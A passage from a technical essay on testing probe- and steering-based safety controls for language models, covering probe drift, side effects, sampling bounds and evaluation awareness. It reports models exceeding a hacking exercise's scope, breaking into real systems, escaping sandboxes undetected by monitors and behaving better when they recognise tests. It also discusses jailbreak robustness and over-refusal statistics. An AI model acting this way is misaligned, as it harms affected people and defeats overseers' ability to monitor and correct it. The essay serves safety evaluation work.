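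How often this happens in unmodified models is less clear. In GPT-2 and the Pythia models, at most 0.8 percent of successful interventions relied on units outside their normal ranges. In Qwen2.5-7B, about 30 percent of DAS's successes on the verb task relied on such units, but only when Liu and Chen prevented DAS from using the usual directions. These figures could be too low, because the check often misses pathways whose units all stay within their normal ranges.

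A probe's direction is fitted to labels and isn't trained to change the output, so a swap along it is less likely to find a hidden pathway. But enforcement edits can be much larger than swaps between real prompts. A developer who uses a swap test to support an enforcement method should therefore repeat the clamping check on activations the method has edited.

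## Testing new inputs, long outputs and side effects

Every test so far used a particular set of prompts, mostly short outputs, and one version of the model. After deployment, the same probe or edit will have to work on unfamiliar prompts, in longer conversations and, before long, on an updated model. Any of these changes can make the probe stop matching the model's behavior, even if it matched in the original tests.

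### How the agreement breaks

In the toy case with two copies of the toxicity signal, prompts from a new domain might raise *b* but not *a*, so the probe would read "safe" while the output was toxic. Real probes seem to fail in a similar way. Wang and colleagues' harmfulness probes performed much worse on unfamiliar data. In *The Illusion of Intent*, removing the most predictive words from the prompts lowered the AUROC of probes for malicious intent from 1.0 to below 0.10, which means the probes usually scored a harmless request as more malicious than a malicious one.

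Probes can also produce too many false positives. On a benchmark not used in their training, the probes in *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation* flagged 29 to 42 percent of harmless prompts that sound harmful. An enforcement method built on such a probe would edit many replies that needed no change.

An edit has more chances to fail in a long output. If 2 percent of turns fail and the failures are independent, 18 percent of ten-turn conversations contain at least one. Assuming independence is probably too optimistic, because a bad turn becomes part of the context for the next one.

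When a developer updates the model, both the activations and g change, but the probe stays as it was. Suppose fine-tuning adds the same vector c to every activation. The probe's raw score becomes

w · (h + c) + b = (w · h + b) + w · c

If w · c is −2, every raw score falls by 2. An activation that used to get a probability of 0.05 now gets 0.007, which meets a limit of 0.01 without any edit. The AUROC doesn't change, because it depends only on the order of the scores. A developer who checks only the AUROC after an update would miss the shift.

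### A test plan

The developer should fix the layer, strength and limits first, then run four kinds of test with those settings.

| Test | What to vary | What to record |
|---|---|---|
| Held-out domains | Topics, formats and sources absent from the probe's training data, including harmless prompts that sound harmful and adversarial prompts | Probe score and judge's verdict, separately for each domain |
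| Multi-turn conversations | Number of turns, with the edit active throughout | Behavior, coherence and repetition at each turn, with and without the edit |
| Unrelated tasks | General knowledge, reasoning and other safety behaviors | Each score with and without the edit |
| New model version | Every fine-tune or change in how the weights are stored | Probe accuracy, the error rate at the chosen limit, and the edit's effect on behavior |

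Results need to be reported separately for each domain because an average can hide a failure like Gemma's on computer code under LiSeCo. Comparing the directions of steering vectors can't replace the behavioral test. In *On the Generalization of Steering Vectors for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness* (2026), vectors fitted on different datasets had moderate cosine similarities of 0.30 to 0.64 in Qwen-3.5 9B, yet steering had no effect on that model's behavior.

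The four tests don't cover deliberate optimization against a probe. People can optimize inputs against a fixed probe, and *Fine-tuning with Harmfulness Probes Leads to Natural Refusals* shows that developers can optimize training against one.

### Side effects on other safety behaviors

The usual check for side effects is a test of general knowledge or mathematics, which may be the wrong place to look. Siu, Crispino and colleagues (2026), in *SteeringSafety*, built a benchmark from 18 datasets that cover nine areas:

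- refusal of harmful requests
- explicit bias
- implicit bias
- hallucinations that contradict the supplied text
- hallucinations that no source supports
- social behaviors, such as sycophancy and prolonging a conversation
- reasoning
- epistemic integrity, such as resisting common misconceptions
- normative judgment, which covers moral dilemmas and political views

They steered Gemma-2-2B, Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen-2.5-7B toward less refusal, less of each kind of hallucination and less of each kind of bias, one goal at a time, and measured the effect on everything else. Two numbers summarize each experiment. With y as a dataset's score before steering and y′ as its score after,

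effectiveness = average of (y′ − y) / (1 − y) over the target's datasets

entanglement = √(average of (y′ − y)² over all other datasets)

Effectiveness is the share of the possible improvement that steering achieved. Entanglement is the typical size of the changes on other datasets, whether good or bad, so it can be small even when one dataset changes a lot. If steering changes the score on one of 16 other datasets by 40 points and leaves the rest unchanged, entanglement is only 10 points.

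The table gives effectiveness divided by entanglement, rounded to one decimal place, for Gemma, Llama and Qwen, in that order. A ratio of 6 could mean that steering closed 60 percent of the gap to a perfect score and typically changed other scores by 10 points. A negative ratio means steering moved the target behavior in the wrong direction.

| Method | Edit | Less refusal | Less hallucination | Less bias |
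|---|---|---|---|---|
| DIM | Removes the mean-difference direction at all layers | – / 6.7 / 4.6 | −0.7 / 0.3 / 0.5 | 5.2 / 5.6 / 6.9 |
| ACE | Sets the component along that direction to a reference average | 6.0 / 7.9 / 9.7 | −1.0 / 0.3 / 1.2 | 2.0 / 4.2 / 2.2 |
| CAA | Adds a mean difference from multiple-choice prompts | 0.0 / 0.9 / 0.2 | 0.0 / 0.8 / 0.2 | −0.4 / 4.3 / −0.1 |
| PCA | Adds the direction of greatest variation | −0.3 / 0.5 / 0.2 | −0.8 / 1.8 / 0.6 | 1.8 / 2.1 / 5.3 |
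| LAT | Adds a similar direction, computed from random pairs, at several layers | −0.7 / −0.3 / 0.3 | −0.3 / 0.2 / 0.9 | 7.1 / 1.4 / 8.4 |

No method is best for every goal. For bias, no method closed even 20 percent of the gap, and the ratios are high mainly because little else changed.

Reasoning changed by less than 2 percent in every case, so a developer who had tested only reasoning would have reported almost no side effects. Social behaviors and normative judgment changed most, by over 10 percent on average in Llama and about 5 percent in the other two models. Some individual results were much worse. Social behaviors degraded by up to 76 percent, and removing refusal reduced performance on moral dilemmas by up to 26 percent. Steering against hallucination shifted political views to the left in Gemma and to the right in Llama, with shifts ranging from 28 percent left to 25 percent right.

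Siu and colleagues obtained these figures after discarding any setting that changed the model's next-token predictions on ordinary instructions by more than a fixed amount. Without this filter, entanglement often more than doubled. They also tried conditional steering, which intervenes only when a prompt's activations resemble a reference vector. For refusal, it was as effective as unfiltered steering, with side effects close to the filtered level. But when they used it to reduce hallucination in Llama, the model began to partly comply with harmful requests, showed far more explicit bias and got worse at moral judgments.

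The refusal experiments deliberately make a model less safe. The benchmark omits the opposite edit because adding the refusal direction tends to make a model refuse everything. So its refusal figures are poor evidence about the side effects of an edit meant to prevent harm.

### Over-refusal and adversarial requests

An edit can also preserve a safety behavior on ordinary prompts but weaken it on adversarial ones. In *Steering Safely or Off a Cliff?*, Goyal and Daumé (2026) studied steering to reduce over-refusal, the tendency to reject harmless requests that sound dangerous. They trained five methods on 256 examples each, including harmful requests that the model should still refuse. They tested safety on plain harmful requests and on 2,500 adversarial prompts, made by combining each of 100 harmful requests with each of 25 jailbreak prompts.

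The next table compares two of the methods. One adds the weights of a linear probe to the activations. The other, partial orthogonalization, finds one direction for over-refusal and one for justified refusal, then subtracts from the first its component along the second. It removes the resulting direction from the activations. The safety score is 1 minus the harm score that a separate classifier gave the replies.

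| Model | Plain requests: before | Probe direction | Partial orthogonalization | Adversarial requests: before | Probe direction | Partial orthogonalization |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.97 | 0.87 | 0.94 | 0.55 | 0.25 | 0.30 |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 0.88 | 0.85 | 0.93 | 0.60 | 0.46 | 0.48 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 0.95 | 0.87 | 0.96 | 0.92 | 0.84 | 0.83 |
| Gemma-2-2B | 0.92 | 0.96 | 0.96 | 0.60 | 0.48 | 0.50 |

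Across all five methods and four models, safety on plain requests changed by between −10 and +5 points. On adversarial requests it fell in all 20 combinations, by 5 to 30 points. The paper's text gives the drop for Llama-3.1-8B as 35 to 55 percent, which is the same drop expressed as a percentage of the starting score of 0.55.

On a hard set of harmless requests, steering raised Llama-3.1-8B's compliance as intended, from 43 percent to 75 percent with the probe direction and to 100 percent with partial orthogonalization. Steering also preserved performance on general knowledge and mathematics in most settings, so these edits would have passed the usual checks.

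Goyal and Daumé suggest a cause for the drop. In a two-dimensional plot of Qwen's activations, harmful requests with a jailbreak prompt lay much closer to harmless requests than plain harmful requests did. An edit that makes the model more likely to answer requests in that area would then also affect the jailbreak requests. This would explain why partial orthogonalization protected refusals of plain harmful requests better than refusals of jailbreak requests, since it used plain harmful requests to estimate which direction to protect. A two-dimensional plot can't establish the cause, and the 2,500 replies came from only 25 jailbreak prompts, a small sample of possible attacks. Still, the drop appeared in every model and with every method.

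They found a similar pattern when steering models to rely on supplied text over their own memory. The models followed relevant text better, but irrelevant or misleading text also misled them more often.

### Editing only the tokens on the wrong side

Uniform steering adds the same vector to every token's activation, including those that were already fine. Two newer methods edit a token only when the probe puts it on the wrong side. Herbster, Zborowski and colleagues (2026), in *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence*, train a linear probe to distinguish, say, honest from dishonest replies, and use its weights as the direction v, scaled to length 1. A token's projection is p = v · h, and the probe's boundary lies at p = m, with honest activations above it. The three methods are:

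- Uniform: h′ = h + a × d × v, for every token
- Target: h′ = h + (t − p) × v, if p < m
- Mirror: h′ = h + 2a(m − p) × v, if p < m

Here *d* is the distance between the two classes' average projections, and *a* sets the strength. The target *t* is the honest average plus a chosen number of standard deviations. With *a* = 1, the mirror method reflects the activation across the boundary.

Suppose the boundary is at 0, the honest average is 2, the dishonest average is −2, a is 1, and the target is the honest average. The methods then move projections as follows:

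| Before | Uniform | Target | Mirror |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 6 | 2 | 2 |
| −0.1 | 3.9 | 2 | 0.1 |
| −3 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| −5 | −1 | 2 | 5 |

The target method works like LiSeCo but moves the activation well inside the allowed region instead of to its edge. It guarantees the probe constraint at the edited layer, as does the mirror method when a is above 0.5. Uniform steering does not guarantee this, as the last row shows. The mirror method barely changes the activations of tokens near the boundary, where the probe's predictions are least certain.

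The experiments used Llama-3.3-70B and Qwen3.6-27B, with system prompts that told the model to hide its own mistakes or to dismiss a distressed user. In single replies from Llama, all three methods raised honesty from about 23 to between 62 and 77 on a judge's 100-point scale, compared with about 93 under an honest prompt. Satisfying the probe constraint therefore recovered much of the honest behavior, but not all. Uniform steering did about as well without guaranteeing that the constraint was met. The probe's weights closely matched the mean difference here, which may be why a direction trained for detection steered this well.

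The methods differed more in their side effects. In AlpacaEval, a judge compares steered and unsteered answers to ordinary instructions, and a 50 percent win rate means no loss. Under honesty steering, Llama's steered answers won about 9 percent of the time with both the uniform and target methods, and 42 percent with the mirror method. The target method did badly because ordinary answers, which are neither honest nor dishonest in the sense of the training data, often fell near or below the probe's boundary, and the method then moved them all the way to the target. This problem didn't appear in Qwen or with compassion steering, so a developer would have to run the test on each model and behavior.

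### Results over several turns

For the multi-turn tests, Herbster and colleagues had an unsteered copy of the model play the user. It questioned the steered assistant about its mistakes in 20 scenarios of 5 turns each, and sought emotional support in 40 conversations of 10 turns each. They kept the settings that had worked best in single replies.

All three methods kept the assistant honest or compassionate throughout. In the honesty conversations, coherence stayed close to the honest baseline. In the compassion conversations, it held steady with the target and mirror methods but declined over the 10 turns with uniform steering.

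The experimenters measured repetition by counting repeated four-word sequences and sentences that closely resembled one from an earlier turn. Both counts rise in any long conversation, so they have to be compared with counts from unsteered conversations of the same length. In both tests, uniform steering produced the most repetition, the target method less, and the mirror method the least. In the honesty test, the mirror method's repetition followed the honest baseline.

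A judge scoring only honesty would have given the three methods similar scores. However, five or ten turns with a simulated user are weak evidence about conversations of a hundred turns.

Another test used a game in which two players must deceive the rest to win. Steering the deceivers toward honesty raised their opponents' win rate from 49 to 95 percent with the target method and to 80 percent with the mirror method. The target method had also made Llama much worse at following ordinary instructions, so the deceivers may have lost partly because they played badly. The mirror method's result is better evidence that honesty caused the losses.

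### Probe accuracy after fine-tuning

*Do Activation Monitors Survive Model Updates?* (Duan, 2026) reports the largest test of probes on updated models. Duan trained probes to detect harmfulness, high-stakes situations and personal information, and to distinguish unsafe requests from safe ones that resemble them. Duan then updated Gemma-2-2B and Qwen2.5-7B in 12 ways while keeping the probes fixed. The test covered six layers and five versions of each probe, with 2,520 comparisons in total.

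Quantization, which stores the weights with fewer bits, lowered the AUROC by 0.05 or more in only 1.9 percent of 840 comparisons, and never to below 0.70. LoRA, a form of fine-tuning that trains a small set of added weights, lowered it by at least 0.05 in 43 percent of comparisons, and LoRA on a quantized model did so in 54 percent. After either kind of fine-tuning, about one probe in seven ended below 0.70. Many of the 2,520 comparisons share a model, an update and training data, so they amount to far fewer independent tests, but the gap between 2 and 43 percent is too large for that to explain.

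The type of probe also mattered. Across all updates, large drops appeared in 57 percent of comparisons for personal information, 36 percent for harmfulness and 8 percent for unsafe requests versus safe lookalikes. Most of these probes read the end of the prompt. In a small check of 12 cases, probes that read replies dropped by 0.082 and those that read prompts dropped by 0.030, which suggests that probes may be less reliable for enforcement during generation.

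Results from other studies differ on how serious the problem is. In *Relative Representations Enable Portable White-Box Monitoring Across Language Models* (2026), ordinary probes on Qwen2.5-3B lost roughly 8 to 10 AUROC points after the model was trained on refusals, while quantization alone caused no comparable drop. But in *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation*, probes trained on four base models worked almost as well on their successors, which were either chat models or models that had learned to reason from a stronger model's outputs. The direction between safe and unsafe prompts had rotated by 17 to 35 degrees, yet AUROC changed by only −0.011 to +0.027 on the familiar prompt set and −0.015 to +0.053 on an independent one.

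These probes read the same prompt set as Duan's most stable kind of probe, which may explain part of their success but not all of it, because the probes that lost 8 to 10 points used that set too. The studies also differ in model size, training data and which tokens the probes read, and none of them varied these one at a time. A developer therefore has to measure how many points a probe loses after each fine-tune.

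When a probe loses accuracy, the information it needs is usually still in the activations. In Duan's tests, retrained probes recovered a median of 98 percent of the lost performance. Another repair needs no labels. It runs the same prompts through the old and new models and fits a matrix A that maps each new activation h back to the old one, so the old probe can use Ah as its input. This repaired all 111 cases that needed it, although a case counted as repaired if the probe regained half the lost AUROC or rose above 0.70.

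The repair changes the direction used for enforcement. Since w · (Ah) = (Aᵀw) · h, where Aᵀ is the transpose of A, the repaired probe has weights Aᵀw on the new activations, and the shortest edit is now along Aᵀw. Even if the old edit worked well, nobody has tested how the new one affects behavior.

### Whether the edit still works

The best evidence that an edit can survive fine-tuning comes from Herbster and colleagues. They took an honesty direction from the original Llama-3.3-70B and applied it to a version fine-tuned on risky financial advice, which had made the model misbehave on unrelated topics too. The fine-tuned model's score on MASK, a test of whether models lie under pressure, rose from 46.2 percent to 79.4 percent with the target method and 74.6 percent with the mirror method. The unsteered original scored 56.3 percent. However, steering didn't undo everything the fine-tuning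 had changed, since 21 to 24 percent of the model's replies on a broader test were still misaligned, down from 41 percent.

Other edits carry over less completely. *Small Vectors, Big Effects* (2025) tested steering vectors for mathematics on related models. Vectors trained on chat or mathematics versions gave the base models 28 to 74 percent of the improvement that the base models' own vectors gave. A safety developer would usually transfer edits in the opposite direction, from an older version to a newer one, where the loss may differ.

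Refitting the probe doesn't guarantee a stable effect either. In *Decodable In-Context State and Model Output Across Training*, Ravulapalli and Chadha (2026) gave Pythia-1.4B lists of paired words and asked it to recall a partner. When the probe and the model's answer disagreed, they steered toward the probe's answer. This lowered accuracy from 25.5 to 23.8 percent at training step 8,000 but raised it from 32.3 to 75.3 percent at step 143,000, though these checkpoints are much further apart than a model and its fine-tune. When they steered toward the correct answer instead, they could already repair 239 of 298 errors at step 8,000, compared with 56 when the probe chose the target. The two edits are identical whenever the probe is right, so this gap comes from the probe's mistakes.

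An independent researcher proposed the necessity check for safety probes and also ran a companion experiment on fine-tuning. There too, a probe could detect a behavior even though removing the probe's direction didn't make the behavior rarer. In the original experiments, removing a logistic-regression direction for refusal in Mistral-7B failed to make refusals rarer at three of four checkpoints. In a related observation, Anthropic found that the causal effects of individual features in its Claude Mythos Preview model often changed during post-training. A developer should therefore repeat the removal and steering tests after fine-tuning, even if the probe's accuracy hasn't changed.

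Fine-tuning can also damage the behavior itself. Hossain, Puppala and colleagues report in *When Safety Geometry Collapses* that guard models, which other systems use to screen for unsafe content, can lose all their safety alignment after ordinary specialization on harmless data. Realigning the probe may restore f, but it doesn't change the model's weights, so the model's unedited behavior remains as fine-tuning left it.

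## Wording a safety claim that rests on representations

The table lists, from weakest to strongest, four claims a developer could make about an enforcement method after running the tests.

| Claim | Content | Evidence it needs |
|---|---|---|
| Region | Every edited activation has a probe score within the limit | A proof about the edit, and a check that the code carries it out correctly |
| Measured rate | On stated inputs, a stated judge accepted a measured share of the outputs | Enough independent outputs, written while the edit is running, and the judge's error rate |
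| Deployment | The rate will stay within a limit in real use | A measured rate, evidence that real inputs resemble the tested ones, evidence that the model acts in use as it does in tests, and monitoring after release |
| Every input | No input leads to an unacceptable output | A proof that covers the remaining layers and the judge, or a check on each output before anyone receives it |

LiSeCo's formula supports only the region claim. To extend that claim to every input, a developer would need to prove that the margin condition holds for every activation that can occur, and none of the methods discussed so far provides that proof. Testing more outputs can't establish it either, because an untested input may be an exception.

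A measured rate means little without the test conditions and counts behind it. In 2026, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models, gave Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 a hacking exercise on a simulated network. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that the model took actions beyond the exercise that affected real people and organizations in 9 of 43 runs. That is 21 percent, with a 95 percent interval of about 11 to 35 percent.

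Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes a search of about 481 million other transcripts, mostly from tests and training, that found four incidents in which Claude models broke into real systems, or fewer than one per 100 million. The first figure comes from a hacking exercise with an internet connection and the usual cyber safeguards switched off. Only 2 percent of the transcripts behind the second figure showed even a sign of internet access.

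### How much a clean sample shows

Suppose the true violation rate is p. The chance of seeing no violations in n independent outputs is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this to 5 percent and solving for p gives the 95 percent upper bound:

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

| Independent outputs, none in violation | 95% upper bound on the rate | Violations in a million responses at that rate |
|---|---|---|
| 500 | 0.6% | about 6,000 |
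| 3,000 | 0.1% | about 1,000 |
| 300,000 | 0.001% | about 10 |

The bound is an upper limit on the violation rate, not an estimate of it. After 3,000 outputs with no violations, the true rate may well be zero, but a developer who then serves a million responses can't rule out a thousand violations.

The bound is higher when a sample contains violations. With two, it is about 6.3/n. Anthropic's *Claude Sonnet 4.5 system card*, a 2025 report on the model's safety tests, describes about 52,000 prompts that tempted the model to act deceptively for its own benefit. The model did so twice. If the prompts were independent, the upper bound would be 0.012 percent.

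The prompts probably weren't independent. In a passage from the later card for Claude Haiku 4.5, quoted by the blogger Simon Willison, Anthropic describes its suite as many similar variants of three core scenarios. Similar prompts tend to succeed or fail together, so they provide less information than the same number of independent prompts. As an extreme case, suppose a developer combines 100 requests with each of 25 jailbreak prompts, as Goyal and Daumé did, and finds no violations. If each jailbreak prompt either always works or never does, the 2,500 outputs count as only 25 independent tests of jailbreaks, and the upper bound is 11 percent instead of 0.12 percent.

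The judge's mistakes also loosen the bound. If the judge catches only 80 percent of violations, the developer has to divide the bound by 0.8, which raises it from 0.6 percent to 0.75 percent.

Ordinary testing is unlikely to catch very rare behavior. Anthropic's card considers a model that inserts a security flaw into code about once in a million requests. A sample of 52,000 requests would have only a 5 percent chance of containing such a flaw, and a 95 percent chance would require about 3 million. Anthropic therefore tested whether models could misbehave that rarely on purpose. It told each model how many times it would be run and that 10 percent of the runs were tests, then asked it to output a certain word at least once but never in a test. No model did this reliably in simulated deployments of more than 1,000 runs. This is reassuring about models that would have to set the rate themselves,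 but not about a model that misbehaves only when it sees a rare trigger, because the trigger already makes the misbehavior rare.

### Why perfect region membership doesn't tighten the bound

A developer who has checked a million edited activations and found every one in the allowed region might hope to claim a lower violation rate. The law of total probability shows why this doesn't work:

P(violation) = P(violation | in region) × P(in region) + P(violation | outside) × P(outside)

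For a method like LiSeCo, P(in region) is 1 by construction, so the second term is zero and P(violation) equals P(violation | in region). The proof gives no value for that probability. The only evidence about it is the sample of outputs, which the developer has already used to compute the bound.

Every output from the method has perfect membership, so membership can't distinguish outputs that violate the behavioral constraint from those that satisfy it. In LiSeCo's language tests, membership was perfect at the edited layers in every setting, but the outputs varied widely.

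When a probe is used as a monitor, its reading varies and can be informative. But the developer still has to judge a sample of the outputs the probe passed to estimate how many are bad.

### A weak and a sound version of one claim

Suppose a company uses an edit like LiSeCo's on a customer-service assistant. A weak claim would be:

> The assistant's activations provably stay in the safe region, so its replies are safe.

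The first "safe" is the name of a region and the second is a property of replies. The word "so" hides the whole question of whether one implies the other. A sound version, with invented numbers, would be:

> At layers 8 and later, the edited activation for each reply token has a probe score of at most 0.01, whatever the input. We also generated one reply to each of 3,000 customer requests drawn at random from June's logs, and our toxicity classifier flagged none of the replies. In a separate check against human labels, the classifier caught 90 percent of toxic replies, so we estimate with 95 percent confidence that the rate of toxic replies to such requests is below about 0.11 percent. We have not tested deliberate attacks, conversations of more than five turns or later versions of the model.

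This is still only a region claim and a measured rate. To claim anything about deployment, the company would have to argue that July's customers will resemble June's, and that the probe and the behavior will still agree if the inputs shift.

UK AISI gives a good example of careful wording in its summary of sabotage tests on two Anthropic models, Claude Mythos Preview and Claude Opus 4.7. Neither model spontaneously tried to sabotage safety research. AISI calls this encouraging but insufficient to conclude that models will never do so in real conditions, partly because the two models may have recognized the tests.

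Anthropic uses graded words instead of percentages for its claims about deployment. Its *Risk Report* (2026) divides the case on misalignment into separate claims, some of which it rates only "somewhat unlikely" or "somewhat likely", and lists as a limitation that models may recognize tests more often than the company believes. Such ratings are hard to check, but Anthropic can still revise them in response to evidence. In September 2026, after the hacking incidents, its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos 5.1 rated the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment as low, up from very low.

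### Checking the text instead

A developer who wants a guarantee about the output can check the output itself. *Guaranteed Generation from Large Language Models* (Kim, Thonet and colleagues, 2024) describes a method for this called GUARD, which samples complete texts from a model until one meets the constraint. The user receives only texts that passed the check, so the constraint holds whenever GUARD returns an answer.

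Kim and colleagues also want the answers to stay close to what the original model would have written. With p(y) as the original model's probability of writing text y, and c(y) as 1 if the text passes and 0 if it fails, their ideal distribution is

q(y) = p(y) × c(y) / Z

where Z is the total probability of all texts that pass. Drawing from the original model until a text passes produces exactly this distribution. But it takes 1/Z attempts on average, so if one text in a thousand passes, the user waits for a thousand attempts.

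Fine-tuning alone can't provide the guarantee, because a fine-tuned model still gives every token a nonzero probability. Blocking forbidden tokens at each step works for a banned word, but it changes the rest of the text. Suppose a model begins with A or B equally often. After A, it writes the banned word 90 percent of the time, and after B it never does. Among the texts without the banned word, only 0.05/0.55, or 9 percent, begin with A. Blocking the word raises that share to half. Kim and colleagues prove that, unless P = NP, there are models and constraints for which no efficient model that writes one token at a time can match q.

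GUARD therefore trains a second model, p′, to approximate q, and then draws from p′ until a text passes. If q′ is the distribution of the texts that come out and A is now the share of p′'s texts that pass, then

KL(q‖p′) = KL(q‖q′) − ln A

KL measures how much one distribution differs from another and is never negative. Neither term on the right can exceed the left side, so bringing p′ closer to q limits both the distortion and the number of attempts. In experiments with required strings and with positive endings for stories that began badly, every output met the constraint.

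GUARD's guarantee is only as good as the test c. A string search can check whether a text contains a required string. Deciding whether an ending is positive takes judgment, so an automatic test will probably be another trained classifier. In that case, GUARD guarantees only that the classifier accepts the text. This is still better than LiSeCo's guarantee, because no layers remain between GUARD's check and the output.

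Suppose 10 percent of a model's texts are toxic, and a classifier rejects 95 percent of those and no others. The toxic share of the remaining texts is 0.005/0.905, or about 0.55 percent, but an attacker can search for prompts that produce the texts the classifier misses.

| Property | What a check of the text can settle | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| A phrase is absent | A string search settles it | Paraphrases |
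| The output is valid JSON | A parser settles it | Whether the values are right |
| A formal proof is correct | A proof checker settles it | Whether the theorem is the one the user wanted |
| The reply isn't toxic | Whether a classifier accepts it | The classifier's mistakes |
| The reply is true | Whether it agrees with a chosen reference | Errors and gaps in the reference |
| The reply is harmless | Whether it contains known dangerous content | What the reader does with it, perhaps combined with other replies |
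| The reply is honest | Little, because a false statement may be a lie or a mistake | What the model represents as true |

A developer also needs to decide what happens when no text passes, since GUARD would otherwise keep sampling forever. For a safety filter, a fixed refusal is the obvious choice.

### What a guarantee about the world would take

Harmlessness depends on what happens after the model outputs text, so a guarantee of harmlessness has to cover more than the text. In 2024, Dalrymple and colleagues proposed a framework for such guarantees called "guaranteed safe AI". In this framework, a world model describes mathematically how the AI system's actions affect the world, a safety specification defines which effects are acceptable, and a verifier produces a checkable proof that the system meets the specification according to the world model.

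LiSeCo has a proof, and the limit on the probe's score serves as its specification. But that specification concerns activations, and LiSeCo has nothing that corresponds to the world model. A world model would have to describe the remaining layers, how the text is generated and, for harms outside the text, what people do with it. GUARD doesn't need a world model because it covers only properties of the text. The latent safety filters for carts are closer to the proposal because their condition refers to the cart's physical state.

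Even a complete proof of this kind would depend on the accuracy of the world model. Barez and colleagues warn that safety guarantees based on incomplete understanding may fail unexpectedly, and this applies to world models as much as to probes. The proposal's advantage is that the theorem includes the assumption that the world model is accurate, so critics can examine it. The weak claim about the customer-service assistant omits the corresponding assumption, that a low probe score means an acceptable reply. Nobody has a world model that could predict how arbitrary text would affect its readers, so for chat models the proposal remains a long-term goal.

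### When the model recognizes a test

Evidence from outputs also has a serious weakness, because a model may behave better when it recognizes a test. Even a million test outputs with no violations could therefore understate how often the model violates the behavioral constraint in deployment.

peralice (2026), in *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, tested this on a task that tempts models to cheat. Adding one line, which said that the environment was part of a benchmark measuring agent behavior, cut the cheating rate of Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 from 34 to 7 percent. For its predecessor, Fable 5.1, the rate went from 57 to 53 percent. peralice calls the result tentative, and it covers a single environment, but a drop of that size would matter far more than the sampling error in most safety tests.

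Models can usually tell tests apart from real use. *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (Souly, Kirk and colleagues, 2026) tested this ability in four models, and in AISI's later sabotage tests every model reliably distinguished the test scenarios from deployment data when asked to. Many models also mention, unprompted, that they might be in a test. According to the Chinese news site 凤凰网科技, in *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), AISI's December report, *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), found that models sometimes perform differently depending on whether they are monitored.

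The same report is mainly about monitors, which are usually language models that read an AI agent's actions and written reasoning and try to stop it before it does harm. The accompanying technical report, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026), concludes that many of the properties that make it possible to monitor agents are weakening, some faster than expected.

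凤凰网科技 also gives some of the report's figures. Without writing out any working, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved mathematics problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes. The best earlier model solved problems that would take the student 6 minutes. In another test, models tried to escape from a simulated sandbox while a monitor watched only their actions. Claude Mythos 5.2 escaped the weakest sandbox without raising an alarm in 45 percent of the attempts it carried out, while earlier models stayed below 15 percent. AISI tested a pre-release version with its safeguards off. The 45 percent excludes refusals, which made up 64 percent of the model's runs. If it refused equally often in the weakest sandbox, about 16 percent of all runs there were undetected escapes.

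These results are a good reason to collect evidence from activations. A probe doesn't need the model to write down its reasoning, and unlike a test of behavior, it may detect that the model has recognized the test. But these results aren't evidence that probes would do better than text monitors. The sandbagging probes described earlier did little better than chance on models that never mentioned what they were doing.

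### Suppressing the representation of being tested

Anthropic has used internal evidence to estimate how much a model's recognition of a test affects its behavior. For Claude Sonnet 4.5, its researchers chose 14 vectors that might represent being in a test or a fictional situation. Ten were sparse-autoencoder features, with labels such as "fake or suspicious content". The other four were differences between the activations for contrasting prompts, such as one calling the scenario fictional and one calling it real. The researchers steered against each vector at every token and measured the behavior again.

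| Test | Prompts | Mentioned being tested, no steering | Misaligned actions, no steering | Misaligned actions, vector suppressed | Claude Sonnet 4, no steering |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tempting scenarios ("honeypots") | 100 | over 80% | 0% | 0 to 9%, depending on the vector | about 11% |
| Sabotage of research | 50 | 100% | 0% | up to a few percent | over 40% |
| Financial crimes | not given | 10% | 0% | 0% | not given |

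Suppressing ten random features produced no misaligned actions in the honeypot test, so the increase wasn't a general effect of steering. The highest figure is the largest of 14 results on only 100 prompts, so chance has probably raised it somewhat.

The first row also shows the limits of the sampling arithmetic. No misaligned actions in 100 prompts gives an upper bound of 3 percent, yet the rate reached 8 or 9 percent with some vectors suppressed. The bound was correct for a model that recognized most of the prompts as tests, but it didn't cover how the model would act if it didn't recognize them.

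In longer simulated conversations, suppressing certain vectors again made concerning behavior more common, mostly because the model went along with harmful instructions. Anthropic concluded that recognizing tests explained part, but not all, of Sonnet 4.5's improvement over earlier models. According to Fortune (2025), the outside evaluator Apollo Research also couldn't rule out that test awareness contributed to the model's low rate of deception.

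Anthropic declined to publish full results for Claude Haiku 4.5 from the suite of tempting scenarios, because the model recognized them so often that the company didn't trust the results to reflect real situations. In April 2026, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview again used suppression. Anthropic looked for unspoken test awareness in the model's activations and then studied the effect of suppressing it, according to Yalvaçer's *An In-Depth Analysis of the Claude Mythos System Card*. Deceptive behavior and cooperation with misuse both rose slightly but consistently, according to akulakov's *Claude Mythos Preview hides its reasoning*. For Claude Sonnet 5, Anthropic reports that the model's internal representations largely distinguish tests from real use but that the effects on behavior have so far been modest.

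The November 2026 card for Claude Mythos 5.2 reports a different kind of measurement. An investigator with interpretability tools reviewed transcripts of simulated conversations, and a judge scored how strongly the model's internal signs of test awareness were connected to its choices. The judge connected them to a concrete choice in 43 percent of transcripts, compared with 32 to 36 percent for three earlier models. In *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, cheema (2026) objects that the card gives little or no estimate of how awareness changed the behavior, or even in which direction. The objection seems right, because a model might choose to mention the test and then do exactly what it would have done anyway, and that would count toward the 43 percent.

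### Whether suppression reveals deployment behavior

Suppressing a representation and measuring again is a steering experiment, so the problems with steering apply. A low reading along the vector meets the probe constraint, but it doesn't guarantee the behavioral constraint, which is that the model now acts as it would in real use.

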